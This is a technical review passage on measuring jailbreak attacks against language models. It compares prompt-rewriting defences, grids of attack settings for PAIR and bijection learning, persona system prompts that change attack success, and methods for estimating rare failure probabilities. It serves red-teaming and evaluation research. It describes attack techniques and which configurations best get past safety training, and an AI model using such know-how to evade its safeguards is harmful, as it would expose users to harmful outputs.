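The audit's rewriting defence comes from Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*. They instructed the target model to alter the prompt in one of seven ways. Three change single words, by correcting the spelling, putting the verbs in the past tense or substituting synonyms. Three change whole sentences, by translating the prompt into French, summarising it or paraphrasing it. The last converts the prompt to Markdown.

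They attacked three models with prompts for 50 harmful requests. They made ten altered copies of each prompt and took a majority vote. They also trained a small network to choose the transformations for each prompt. The table gives the attack success rate over requests.

| Alteration | GCG, Vicuna | PAIR, Vicuna | AutoDAN, Vicuna | PAIR, Llama 2 | AutoDAN, Llama 2 | PAIR, GPT-3.5 | AutoDAN, GPT-3.5 |
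|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86% | 76% | 92% | 58% |
| Spelling | 14% | 52% | 50% | 60% | 28% | 62% | 10% |
| Verb tense | 22% | 50% | 48% | 56% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Synonyms | 10% | 48% | 44% | 50% | 18% | 52% | 4% |
| Translation | 8% | 46% | 48% | 60% | 34% | 48% | 0% |
| Markdown | 6% | 34% | 36% | 34% | 6% | 40% | 2% |
| Paraphrase | 12% | 40% | 52% | 48% | 10% | 50% | 4% |
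| Summary | 4% | 28% | 28% | 28% | 0% | 34% | 0% |
| Learned choice | 2% | 20% | 26% | 24% | 0% | 28% | 0% |

Every alteration lowered the success of both fluent attacks on every model. The cause is in doubt, though, because correcting spelling halved PAIR's ASR on Vicuna, yet Ji and colleagues note that PAIR's prompts rarely contain spelling mistakes, and the spelling check barely changed their published example. Paraphrasing reduced the ASR by another 12 points, but with 50 requests the standard error of that difference is about 10 points.

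A nearly unchanged prompt may fail because the original was unreliable, and majority voting lowers any success rate that is already below one half. The model correcting the prompts may also have refused harmful ones or toned them down. Sending unaltered copies through the same vote would have separated these effects from the effect of rewording.

Summarising did weaken PAIR on Vicuna by 24 points more than the spelling correction, with a standard error of about 9.5 points. Ji and colleagues explain that a summary can remove the fictional setting that a PAIR attack depends on. In the terms used for paraphrases, this lowers $k$, the share of variants that keep the attack content.

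They also estimated $k$ for optimised suffixes by having Vicuna paraphrase 100 GCG prompts and sorting the results by hand. In 83 of them, the unreadable suffix became a readable instruction, such as a request for a cheerful tone or a particular output format. In the other 17, it disappeared. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the paraphraser, it usually discarded the suffix, so $k$ depends heavily on which model rewrites the prompt. GCG's ASR on Vicuna was still only 12% after paraphrasing. If the 83% applies there too, and ignoring the effect of the vote, the versions that kept the content worked at most about 14% of the time, so putting the suffix into words removed most of its effect.

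### Why the results differ

The largest difference is probably how the prompts were chosen for each test. PAIR and AutoDAN search for a prompt that works on a particular model, and success in that search tends to overstate how reliably the prompt works. Ji and colleagues' results suggest that this happened. PAIR's undefended ASR is 100% on Vicuna and 86% on Llama 2 in their main comparison, but 76% and 16% in a second experiment.

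The audit instead kept all 100 prompts, whether or not they worked. Suppose 48 prompts each succeed against Phi-4 half the time and the other 52 never do. Sending all 100 once would produce about 24 successes. Resending only those 24 would produce about 12, an apparent halving, while resending all 100 would produce about 24 again. A stable average therefore doesn't mean that the same attacks kept working, since new successes can replace lost ones. The audit's published records could show how many of the 24 prompts that succeeded against Phi-4 unaltered also won the vote after rewriting.

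*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) provides a similar test, but with requests that weren't selected because they had worked. It compares harmful requests translated into 44 languages with paraphrases of the same requests. On OLMo 3.1, the translations succeeded 9.3% of the time and the paraphrases 11.2%, with the paraphrases ahead in 43 languages. The paraphrases were also ahead on three other models, by 0.06 to 0.98 points. These are plain requests, not jailbreaks, but the results show that rewording doesn't generally reduce success when the original wasn't selected for having worked.

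Public jailbreaks may also be more robust than freshly optimised ones, because people share prompts that work for others, possibly on several models and after small edits. Ji and colleagues' second experiment shows how much such selection can matter. They ran the searches against the defended model, so only prompts that worked after alteration counted. With paraphrasing in place, PAIR succeeded on 64% of requests on Vicuna, compared with 76% without a defence. For prompts found by the undefended search, paraphrasing had cut the success rate from 100% to 40%.

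Differences between the models are harder to assess. The earlier tests used models from 2023, and no study here sends the same fluent prompts to both those models and newer ones. Zeng and colleagues suggested that more capable models recover the meaning of altered text more easily, which would help attacks survive on newer models. But GPT-4 and the much weaker Vicuna lost about the same proportion of PAIR successes, and within the audit, masking had opposite effects on Phi-4 and Granite.

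Differences between judges probably explain little of the gap between the audit and the SmoothLLM tests, since Robey and colleagues also used a version of Llama Guard for PAIR. Ji and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the response without showing it the request, so if rewriting changed the request, its rating couldn't reflect whether a harmful response still answered the original. The choice of judge can produce gaps of this size. For attacks that translate requests into less common languages, Nguyen and colleagues measured a mean ASR of 96.0% with keyword matching and 2.7% with a model judge.

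The audit's averages also depend mostly on two of the six models, Phi-4 and Granite. The other four refused every unaltered prompt, so altering the prompts could not lower the jailbreaks' success rate on them, and including them divides any average change on Phi-4 and Granite by three. That result applies only to this collection of prompts. When Pratap and colleagues spread harmful requests over four turns of conversation, the same four models complied in 5% to 76% of cases, and DeepSeek was the most vulnerable of all six.

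## Varying the template, settings and persona around an attack

Pratap and colleagues spread a harmful request over four turns, which changed its context as well as its wording. A tester can also keep the request fixed and vary only the context, such as the template around it or the role the developer gave the model. Automated attacks have many such settings, and papers usually report the ASR for only a few combinations.

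In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested two families of attack over whole grids of settings: PAIR, in which an attacker model revises the prompt, and bijection learning, which puts the request into a letter code. They used 100 HarmBench requests and a classifier as the judge. Each attack builds a new prompt for every request at every setting, so the ASR is the share of requests for which the attack succeeded, not the success rate across variants of one discovered attack.

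They propose two measures. The *Variant Sensitivity Measure* (VSM) shows how far the best setting lies above the average one. *Union Coverage* (UC) is the share of requests that at least one setting breaks. If $S(v)$ is the set of requests broken by setting $v$ and $P$ is the set of all requests tested, then

$$\mathrm{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}, \qquad \mathrm{UC} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_v S(v)\right|}{|P|}.$$

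For bijection learning, the grid combined six versions of the code with six different counts of worked examples, giving 36 settings and 3,600 responses per model. The last column of the table is calculated from the mean ASR.

| Target model | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union Coverage | 36 independent tries at the mean rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.94% | 0.80 | 100% | 99.8% |
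| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.08% | 0.86 | 85% | 92.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.69% | 0.84 | 43% | 62.5% |

A VSM of 0.80 means the best setting did five times as well as the average. On Llama, the best ASR alone leaves out 26 of the 43 requests that at least one setting broke.

### Comparing the union with independent tries

Maple and colleagues interpret a union far above the best ASR as evidence that the settings are complementary, with different settings breaking different requests. But retrying can produce the same gap. If every request had the same chance $a$ of breaking at each setting, and the outcomes were independent, the union over 36 settings would be

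$$1-(1-a)^{36}.$$

At Llama's mean rate of 2.69%, assuming independence gives a union of 62.5%, far above the best single setting, even though the calculation treats the settings as interchangeable. If different settings tended to work on different requests, the observed union would exceed the figure calculated under independence. It was lower than that figure by about 8 points on Qwen and 20 on Llama.

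The shortfall means successes clustered on the same requests. Llama's 97 successes fell on 43 requests, an average of 2.3 each, and only the first success on a request adds to the union. This would happen if some requests were easier to break than others. For example, if half the requests never broke and the other half broke 5.4% of the time at every setting, the mean would still be 2.7% but the union would be 43%.

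Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, give the general formula. If request $i$ breaks with probability $p_i$ on each independent try, the expected share broken after $k$ tries is

$$1-\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p_i)^k\right] \;\le\; 1-\left(1-\mathbb{E}[p_i]\right)^k,$$

and for $k$ above one the two sides are equal only if every request has the same $p_i$. SABER, the forecasting method of Feng and colleagues, applies the same averaging with a Beta distribution for $p_i$. In the data from Hughes and colleagues, Llama 3 8B broke faster than the other models. Every request broke within the budget, so it had no group of very hard requests to slow the average down.

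On Mistral, the full union can't reveal clustering, because even independent tries would leave only 0.2 of the 100 requests unbroken. Parts of the grid are more informative, so each row of the next table keeps the code fixed and combines the results for all six numbers of examples. The independent figures use each setting's measured ASR, not the mean.

| Target model | Letters the code leaves unchanged | Union over six settings | Independent prediction |
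|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 18 | 42% | 61% |
| Mistral-7B | 26 | 95% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18 | 12% | 17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26 | 83% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 | 16% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26 | 31% | 49% |

Settings that differed only in the number of examples tended to break the same requests, while settings that used different codes overlapped no more than expected by chance. On Llama, one code broke 16 requests and another broke 31, with four in common, compared with five expected if the two were independent. On Qwen, the overlap was ten requests, exactly the number expected. The counts are small, but they suggest that trying six different numbers of examples adds much less than running six independent tests, while trying a new code is closer to a fresh attempt.

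The three PAIR templates also succeeded almost independently of one another. With one round of revision on Mistral, the best template succeeded on 24% of requests and the three together on 48%, close to the 49% expected if they were independent. With three rounds, the three together succeeded on 88%, compared with an expected 93%. On Qwen, they succeeded on 66% with one round and 93% with three, compared with an expected 68% and 96%. The templates may not differ in any important way, in which case running one template three times would cover about as many requests. Alternatively, some requests may be harder than others while each template specialises a little, and the two effects nearly cancel out. Maple and colleagues ran one search per setting, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

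Chouldechova and colleagues ran the missing control for Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies only the model's sampling settings. Its developers had made eight attempts at each of 49 settings and counted a request as broken if the best response passed the judge. They reported an ASR of 89%, against 31% for GCG, but GCG had only one response per request. Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses at every setting and found that the single-response ASR barely differed between most settings. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from counting any success among many tries. For bijection learning, the equivalent control would be to sample 36 responses at the best setting.

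Nguyen and colleagues show how much the number of tries can matter. On Vicuna, a fictional-scenario attack called DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests with one response per prompt and 66% with five. They also cut a rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, and its ASR fell from 64% to 16%. With both changes, the rewriting attack went from leading DeepInception by 32 points to trailing it by 50. This supports the argument that a single configuration is a poor basis for ranking attacks, but it also means that reports of a union should include the number of tries behind it.

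### What a mean over the grid measures

The mean ASR gives every tested setting equal weight, so it depends on which settings the researcher included. On Qwen and Llama, 24 of the 36 settings never succeeded. Leaving them out would raise Llama's mean from 2.7% to 8.1% and lower its VSM from 0.84 to 0.52, without changing the best ASR or the union. Adding more settings that never succeed would push the VSM towards 1.

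Those zeros may reflect a failure to understand the prompts rather than safety training. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes a capability threshold for attacks that require a model to decode a transformed prompt. Models below the threshold misunderstand the prompt and so reply harmlessly. This is plausible for models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and a more capable model could respond quite differently at the same settings.

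The six most successful settings use a version of the code that, by Maple and colleagues' definition, leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so the request after the examples is in plain English. These settings account for 69% of the successes on Mistral, 93% on Qwen and 64% on Llama. The grid has no column for the request without any examples, so it can't show how much of this success the attack caused.

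The PAIR results depend on the grid in a similar way. The VSM on Mistral is 0.425 over nine settings, including some that stop the search after one or two rounds, but 0.14 over the three settings with three rounds. Most of the apparent sensitivity therefore comes from averaging in the shorter searches, not from the choice of template.

Chance also inflates the VSM, because the best ASR is the highest of many noisy measurements. If all 36 settings had a true rate of 2.69% and independent outcomes, the best would score about 6.6% on 100 requests, giving a VSM of about 0.6 even though the settings made no difference. Llama's best setting scored 17%, so its settings did matter, but its VSM of 0.84 has to be compared with 0.6, not zero. Choosing the best setting on one half of the requests and measuring it on the other half would remove this bias.

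Maple and colleagues ask for a mean "under an explicit variant distribution", which allows unequal weights. Equal weights describe someone who picks a setting at random from the grid. An attacker would pick the settings that work, and an ordinary user would never write in a letter code, so the 2.69% isn't the probability of failure for either of them. Weighting by real use requires separate evidence about what people send.

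A union has the opposite weakness, because adding a setting can never lower it. With enough settings, it can approach 100% on any model that fails occasionally, and a judge's false positives also push it up. False positives were probably not a large problem on Llama, since the classifier flagged none of the 2,400 responses from the settings that never succeeded. The classifier may still make more mistakes on responses that engage with the request.

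Maple and colleagues also plot how coverage grows as settings are added, which is more useful than the final union alone. But they choose the order after seeing the results, always adding a setting that contributes new successes. An attacker who doesn't know this order would gain coverage more slowly. Averaging the curve over random orders would show the coverage to expect from trying a given number of settings.

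They consider the objection that the best ASR is the right figure because it shows what an attacker can achieve. They would keep it and add the other measures, since an attacker who can try several settings will break more requests than the best setting does alone. That is correct, and it supports reporting coverage more strongly than reporting VSM. Publishing the outcome for every request and setting would let readers calculate both, along with the overlaps, which a list of ASRs doesn't show.

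### The same attack under different personas

The attacker controls the settings in those grids. A developer also changes the context around a prompt by writing a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the attack text fixed and changed only the system prompt.

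Park and colleagues described the model as having one of the Big Five personality traits. The persona for conscientiousness, for example, is an organised and cautious person who takes responsibilities seriously. None of the descriptions mentions safety rules or harmful requests. They generated each attack without a persona, then sent the same text to the model with no persona and with each of the five. They used 50 requests from the public AdvBench set, seven open models and three attacks: PAIR, AutoDAN and LAA, which searches for a suffix using the model's token probabilities. GPT-4 judged the responses. Without an attack, no request succeeded, with or without a persona.

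The table shows the ASR over requests for six of the 21 combinations of model and attack.

| Attack and target | No persona | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAA, Llama 2 7B | 2% | 14% | 58% | 16% | 10% | 44% |
| LAA, Llama 2 13B | 14% | 38% | 14% | 18% | 6% | 22% |
| LAA, Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 82% | 86% | 38% | 52% | 72% |
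| AutoDAN, Llama 2 7B | 16% | 16% | 16% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| AutoDAN, Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 58% | 42% | 36% | 2% | 48% |
| PAIR, Llama 2 7B | 4% | 2% | 2% | 8% | 0% | 0% |

No trait was consistently safe or unsafe. Conscientiousness raised LAA's ASR on Llama 2 7B by 56 points but had no effect on Llama 2 13B, and it barely affected the other two attacks on the 7B model. Extraversion more than halved LAA's ASR on Llama 3.1 and slightly raised it on both Llama 2 models.

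Park and colleagues emphasise that at least one persona raised the ASR in 18 of the 21 combinations. With five personas, small rises are likely, and in nine of the 18 the largest rise was only one or two requests. At least one persona also lowered the ASR in 12 combinations. The few large changes are better evidence than the count of 18 that personas affect the ASR.

The rise from 2% to 58% was similar on the full set of 520 AdvBench requests, where ASR went from 1.5% to 54%. On two other public benchmarks, the same attack on the same model had an ASR of 0% with or without a persona. Those tests used a keyword judge, which tends to count too many successes, so it is unlikely to have missed real ones. The large effect may therefore depend on something specific to AdvBench requests or to the suffixes found for them.

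When Park and colleagues raised the temperature from 0, the setting in the main tests, to 1, LAA's ASR on Llama 2 7B without a persona rose from 2% to 20%, and the differences between personas narrowed. With AutoDAN, those differences grew as the temperature rose.

Ordinary role descriptions had effects at least as large. Park and colleagues filtered a public collection for length and content, randomly chose 15 roles, and tested them with LAA on two models. On Llama 2 7B, all 15 raised the ASR, from 2% without a role to between 10% and 86%, with an average of 52%. The standard test without a role therefore gave an unusually low result for this model and attack. On Llama 2 13B, the ASR ranged from 4% to 64% with a role, compared with 14% without one. A role's effect on one model did not reliably predict its effect on the other. "Data Analyst" gave 74% on the 7B model and 12% on the 13B model,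 while "Philosophy Tutor" gave 24% and 64%.

### Separating a persona's wording from its content

A persona could affect the ASR through its meaning or through particular words. To separate the two, Park and colleagues had GPT-4o write 20 paraphrases of each persona, replacing words with synonyms but keeping the number and order of sentences. They selected ten per persona with a BERTScore of at least 0.9. This score compares two texts using a language model's numerical representations of their words, and identical texts score 1.

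| Persona | Original wording, ASR | Ten paraphrases, mean ASR | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 38% | 46.8% | 4.5 points |
| Neuroticism | 22% | 36.8% | 6.8 points |
| Extraversion | 18% | 34.8% | 7.9 points |
| Conscientiousness | 14% | 20.0% | 7.4 points |
| Agreeableness | 6% | 18.4% | 6.8 points |

The paraphrases' average ASRs put the personas in the same order as the originals. Persona identity explained 73.5% of the variance among the 50 paraphrases, and differences in wording within a persona explained the rest, so content clearly mattered on these requests. The full order is less certain, because neuroticism and extraversion differ by only 2 points and conscientiousness and agreeableness by 1.6, both less than the standard error of about 3 points. The results support three levels, with openness at the top, neuroticism and extraversion in the middle, and conscientiousness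 and agreeableness at the bottom.

Wording had an effect that the order does not show. Of the 50 paraphrases, 46 had a higher ASR than their original, three matched it and one was lower. The average rise was 12 points. For four of the five personas, the original had the lowest ASR of all 11 versions. If the original were equally likely to take any rank, that would happen about once in 3,000 experiments, treating the personas as independent and ignoring ties. Something about the original texts or the way GPT-4o rewrites them must have made a systematic difference.

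Paraphrasing changes the conclusion about the agreeableness persona. Its original wording lowered the ASR from 14% without a persona to 6%, so a tester who used only that wording would call the persona protective. The ten paraphrases averaged 18.4%, and only one scored below 14%. Comparisons between personas were more robust to paraphrasing than the comparison between a persona and no persona.

Park and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activations whether an attack would succeed. On Llama 2 7B, paraphrases of the same persona produced similar values along the direction the classifier used, which is further evidence that content has an effect. Those values correlate with ASR partly because the classifier learned from successes and failures under the same personas. When they trained it on the five personas and tested it on the public role descriptions,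 the correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.61.

The paraphrase test covered only one model (Llama 2 13B), one attack (LAA) and one set of 50 requests. Ten paraphrases help to show whether an effect depends on the persona's exact words, but not whether it would hold for other requests. Results for the original personas on another benchmark, MaliciousInstruct, suggest it may not. Openness still had the highest ASR and agreeableness the lowest, but neuroticism, which had raised the ASR from 14% to 22% on AdvBench, lowered it from 27% to 15%.

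## From variant success rates to the probability of failure on real inputs

A variant success rate depends on how the tester chooses the variants. To find out how often a model will fail in a particular use, the tester also needs the *input distribution*, which is how likely each prompt is to reach the model in that use. The same model can have very different input distributions in a company's internal search tool and in a public chatbot.

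### What one neighbourhood contributes

Write $I(x)$ for the probability that a real prompt is exactly $x$, and $p(x)$ for the probability that the model fails on it. The overall probability of failure per prompt is

$$F = \sum_x I(x)\,p(x).$$

Now take a *neighbourhood* $U$, a set of prompts around a found attack, such as every string that differs from it in at most 10% of its characters. Its share of the total is

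$$F_U = \sum_{x \in U} I(x)\,p(x) = I(U)\,\theta_I,$$

where $I(U)$ is the probability that a real prompt falls in the neighbourhood and $\theta_I$ is the failure rate among the real prompts that do. If one prompt in ten million falls in $U$ and 20% of those cause a failure, the neighbourhood contributes $2 \times 10^{-8}$. A service with a billion prompts a day would see about 20 of these failures daily.

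The variant success rate $\theta$ is an average over the same neighbourhood, but it uses the tester's weights. People who mistype tend to hit an adjacent key or leave out a letter, whereas a random swap is just as likely to insert a bracket. If an attack still works after ordinary typing errors but fails with stray brackets, $\theta$ will be lower than $\theta_I$. Even a perfect estimate of $\theta_I$ gives no information about $I(U)$, which can vary by dozens of orders of magnitude from one attack to another.

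### Reweighting the variants

A tester can correct for the difference in weights by multiplying each result by the ratio of the variant's input probability to its drawing probability. For variants $v$ drawn from $D$,

$$F_U = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim D}\left[\frac{I(v)}{D(v)}\,p(v)\right], \qquad \hat F_U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{I(v_i)}{D(v_i)}\,J_i.$$

This is *importance sampling*. The $D(v)$ in the denominator cancels the probability of drawing $v$, so the estimate is correct on average for any $D$ that can produce every prompt in $U$ that real users might send and that might cause a failure. This condition is easy to break. For example, a rule that always changes 10% of the characters will almost never reproduce the original string, which is the version people are most likely to copy and paste, so the tester has to add the original's contribution separately.

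An estimate that is correct on average can still be far off in a single test. Suppose a rule draws from 1,000 variants with equal probability. One of them is a common wording with an input probability of $10^{-4}$, and it always causes a failure. The other 999 have an input probability of $10^{-9}$ each and cause a failure 10% of the time. The true $F_U$ is almost exactly $10^{-4}$. A tester who draws 100 variants has a 90% chance of missing the common wording, in which case the estimate is about $10^{-7}$, a thousand times too low. If the common wording comes up once, the estimate is about $10^{-3}$, ten times too high.

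A standard diagnostic is the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of draw $i$. When the common wording is drawn once, this is about 1, which shows that one draw determines the result. When the tester misses it, all 100 weights are equal and the effective sample size is 100, the maximum, even though the estimate is a thousand times too low.

Taking some of the variants from real prompts limits the weights. If half the draws follow the input distribution within $U$, no weight can exceed $2I(U)$. But this requires real prompts near the attack, and for many attacks there are none. The tester also needs values for both $D(v)$ and $I(v)$. For random character changes, $D(v)$ can be calculated from the rule that generates them, and for paraphrases it can be calculated from the rewriting model's token probabilities. Nobody has a formula for $I(v)$, so testers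 usually substitute a language model's estimate of how likely the text is.

### How improbable a suffix is

*Perplexity* is a summary of that estimate. For a text of $L$ tokens, where the reference model gives token $x_i$ the probability $m(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ after the tokens before it,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{L} m(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)^{-1/L}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m(x) = \mathrm{PPL}(x)^{-L}.$$

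A perplexity of 1,000 means that the geometric mean of the token probabilities is one in a thousand. Most of the GCG suffixes in the measurement that Pratap and colleagues cite had a perplexity above 1,000. A 20-token suffix with a perplexity of exactly 1,000 has a probability of $1000^{-20}$, or $10^{-60}$.

A neighbourhood contains many strings, so its probability is higher than that of the suffix alone. Take the neighbourhood to be all strings that match the suffix in at least 18 of its 20 positions. There are 190 ways to choose the 18 positions, so if each matching token has a probability of about one in a thousand, the neighbourhood's probability is at most $190 \times 10^{-54}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-52}$. At a trillion prompts a day for a century, the expected number of prompts in it would be below $10^{-35}$. Real suffixes mix likely and unlikely tokens, and leaving out the two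 least likely could raise this probability a great deal, but even a trillionfold increase would make no practical difference. The success rate hardly matters either, since $F_U$ can't exceed $I(U)$.

The low probability of the exact string is only part of the reason. Public jailbreaks in the audit by Pratap and colleagues averaged about 400 tokens. At an assumed perplexity of 20, typical of fairly ordinary prose, a text of that length has a probability of $20^{-400}$, or about $10^{-520}$. By this measure a fluent jailbreak, like any long email, is far less probable than the gibberish suffix. But a scenario or a role can be worded in an enormous number of ways, and if most of them work, their combined probability can be substantial. For optimised suffixes, Pratap and colleagues cite figures in which editing 10% of the characters brings the ASR below 1%, which suggests that a suffix has few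 working neighbours. An argument about ordinary use therefore has to show both that the exact string is improbable and that only a small neighbourhood around it works.

### When "improbable and brittle" means safe

The calculation for the suffix supports only the claim that this neighbourhood adds almost nothing to $F$ when people write their own prompts. It does not establish that the model is safe, even if the only known attacks are strings that nobody would type and that stop working after a few changes.

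The total includes every neighbourhood, and most of them are undiscovered. If each failing string has a probability of $10^{-60}$, it would take $10^{54}$ of them to produce a failure probability of one in a million. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ strings of 20 tokens, so only one string in $10^{40}$ would have to fail. Individually improbable strings are also quite common as a class. A particular random 40-digit hexadecimal identifier has a probability of about $10^{-48}$, yet programmers often paste such identifiers into chat windows. Although sampling around one suffix can't reveal how many others exist, sampling ordinary unreadable input can put a limit on their combined effect. If 3,000 independent prompts containing logs, identifiers and garbled text produce no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate for that kind of input below 0.1%, however many separate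 attacks it may contain.

Finding an improbable attack also doesn't show that the model's most likely failure is improbable. GCG doesn't account for how likely anyone is to send a string, so a model could fail on a common question in one language and the search would still return gibberish. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that optimisation can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss others by searching the wrong kind of prompt or stopping at a poor solution. In response to this problem, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search for categories of query instead of exact strings. A category might specify the language and the subject, and the aim is to find categories general enough to occur in real use but specific enough to cause failures reliably.

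An attacker changes the input distribution. Someone who has the suffix and pastes it in submits that prompt with probability 1, so the failure rate is the attack's reliability, whether or not nearby variants work. Publishing a jailbreak has a similar but smaller effect, because curious users copy it. The reference model still assigns the string a probability of $10^{-60}$, but that is the probability of someone composing it by chance.

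Limiting the inference to non-adversarial use answers the last objection but not the other two. The narrower inference holds if three conditions are met: people write their own prompts without trying to cause the failure, no outsider can insert text into what the model reads, and the developer has tested other kinds of input by sampling from something close to real use. The second condition excludes any assistant that reads outside email or web pages, since these can contain hidden instructions like those in the Gemini tests by Shi and colleagues.

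The mix of real inputs can also change after the test. A new feature, a new group of users or another program sending prompts may make a once rare kind of input common. A small $F$ therefore describes only the inputs at the time of measurement.

### Four ways to estimate small probabilities

When the failure rate is much lower than one over the number of samples, ordinary sampling usually finds no failures. The methods in the table are meant to do better, but they don't all estimate the same probability. Some estimate the average failure rate over a distribution of prompts, while others estimate how often responses to a single prompt fail.

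| Method | Prompts | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling and activation extrapolation | A distribution with an exact formula | Probability that the model's top choice for the next token is a particular one |
| Gumbel-tail forecast | A distribution the tester can sample from | Failure probabilities of the worst queries in a much larger sample, and the chance of any failure |
| Propensity bound | One prompt at a time, written by a trained model | A lower bound on how often and how strongly responses show a behaviour |
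| Logit path extrapolation | One prompt | Probability that a response complies |

### Searching for the rare inputs and reweighting them

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a case simple enough that estimates can be checked against the true probabilities. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers. They defined eight input distributions in which each token is drawn independently at random, including hexadecimal strings, Python code fragments and English words in no meaningful order. The models always output the most likely token, so a given prompt always gives the same result. A "failure" occurs when the model outputs a particular chosen token.

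They ran each model on $2^{32}$ random prompts, about 4.3 billion, to establish the true probabilities. They then selected tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ and gave each estimation method about 65,000 model calls, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) treats each position separately, raising the probability of tokens that tend to favour the target output according to the model's gradients. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through whole prompts, replacing one token at a time and favouring prompts that make the target output more likely. Wu and Hilton adapted its replacement step from GCG. They note that importance sampling can turn any method of finding attacks into a probability estimator, provided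 that the tester can calculate the ratio of a prompt's probability under the input distribution to its probability of being drawn by the method.

The other two methods, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) and Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), estimate the probability without searching for prompts that produce the target. QLD records the model's internal activations on about 65,000 random prompts and splits each activation into the part along a chosen direction and the rest. It then combines every first part with every second part to make about 4.3 billion artificial activations and counts how many would produce the target. GLD, a simpler baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

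The table shows the average error over the eight distributions. If $p$ is the true probability and $q$ the estimate, the error is $p/q - \ln(p/q) - 1$, which is zero for a perfect estimate and penalises underestimates more than equally large overestimates.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
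| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

An error of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high. The constant guess has an error of 2.62, which corresponds to an estimate about 5.3 times too low or 36 times too high. Importance sampling therefore improves on the constant guess but is still imprecise. Wu and Hilton think ITGIS does less well on the larger models because it ignores interactions between tokens.

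A developer should expect even larger errors in practice. Many of the raw estimates were zero, where the error measure is undefined, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output with a curve fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer wouldn't have those known probabilities, since they are what the method is meant to estimate. They propose an error measure that stays finite at zero and lets the tester choose how heavily to penalise underestimates.

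The zeros arise because importance sampling returns zero whenever its search finds no prompt that produces the target, even if the true probability is small but positive. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Methods that use activations could in principle handle such cases, so Wu and Hilton remain interested in them despite their worse results.

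QLD depends on the two parts of each activation being independent, but the calculation ensures only the weaker property that they are uncorrelated. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, it improved for a while and then levelled off, still performing worse than importance sampling, so the independence assumption was limiting it. Parulekar and Liu found that QLD tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. Their alternative starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, copies them and moves them slightly, then repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round. If a tenth are kept in each of six rounds, the estimate is $10^{-6}$, and no single round has to produce a one-in-a-million event.

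Parulekar and Liu's method did better than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models, and about as well on the two-layer model, when the penalties for overestimates and underestimates were similar. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, QLD could do better because its errors were usually overestimates. Parulekar and Liu's method is also biased, because it samples from a fitted approximation of the activations that real prompts produce.

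These methods estimate an average over prompts, so they could in theory estimate a tiny $\theta$ for variants of one found attack. Randomly replacing tokens in a suffix gives a distribution with an exact formula and independent tokens, as the experiments require. The outcome is a bigger obstacle, because an affirmative first word is at best a rough sign of compliance, and real failures involve long responses. To estimate $F$ itself, the tester would also need a formula for the distribution of prompts people type. Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate generative model as the input distribution, but the result would then be only as realistic as that model.

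### Extrapolating from the worst queries in a sample

Jones and colleagues need only a sample of queries from the input distribution, not a formula for it. For each query they estimate the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response shows the unwanted behaviour. This is the same quantity as $p(v)$ for a variant. They then use the highest values in a small sample to predict the highest values in a much larger one.

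Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and assume that for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above $\psi$ falls linearly with $\psi$. Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in random samples, predicts this pattern for a broad class of distributions whose maxima follow a Gumbel curve. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches, the line implies that $-\log Q(n)$ follows a power law in $n$.

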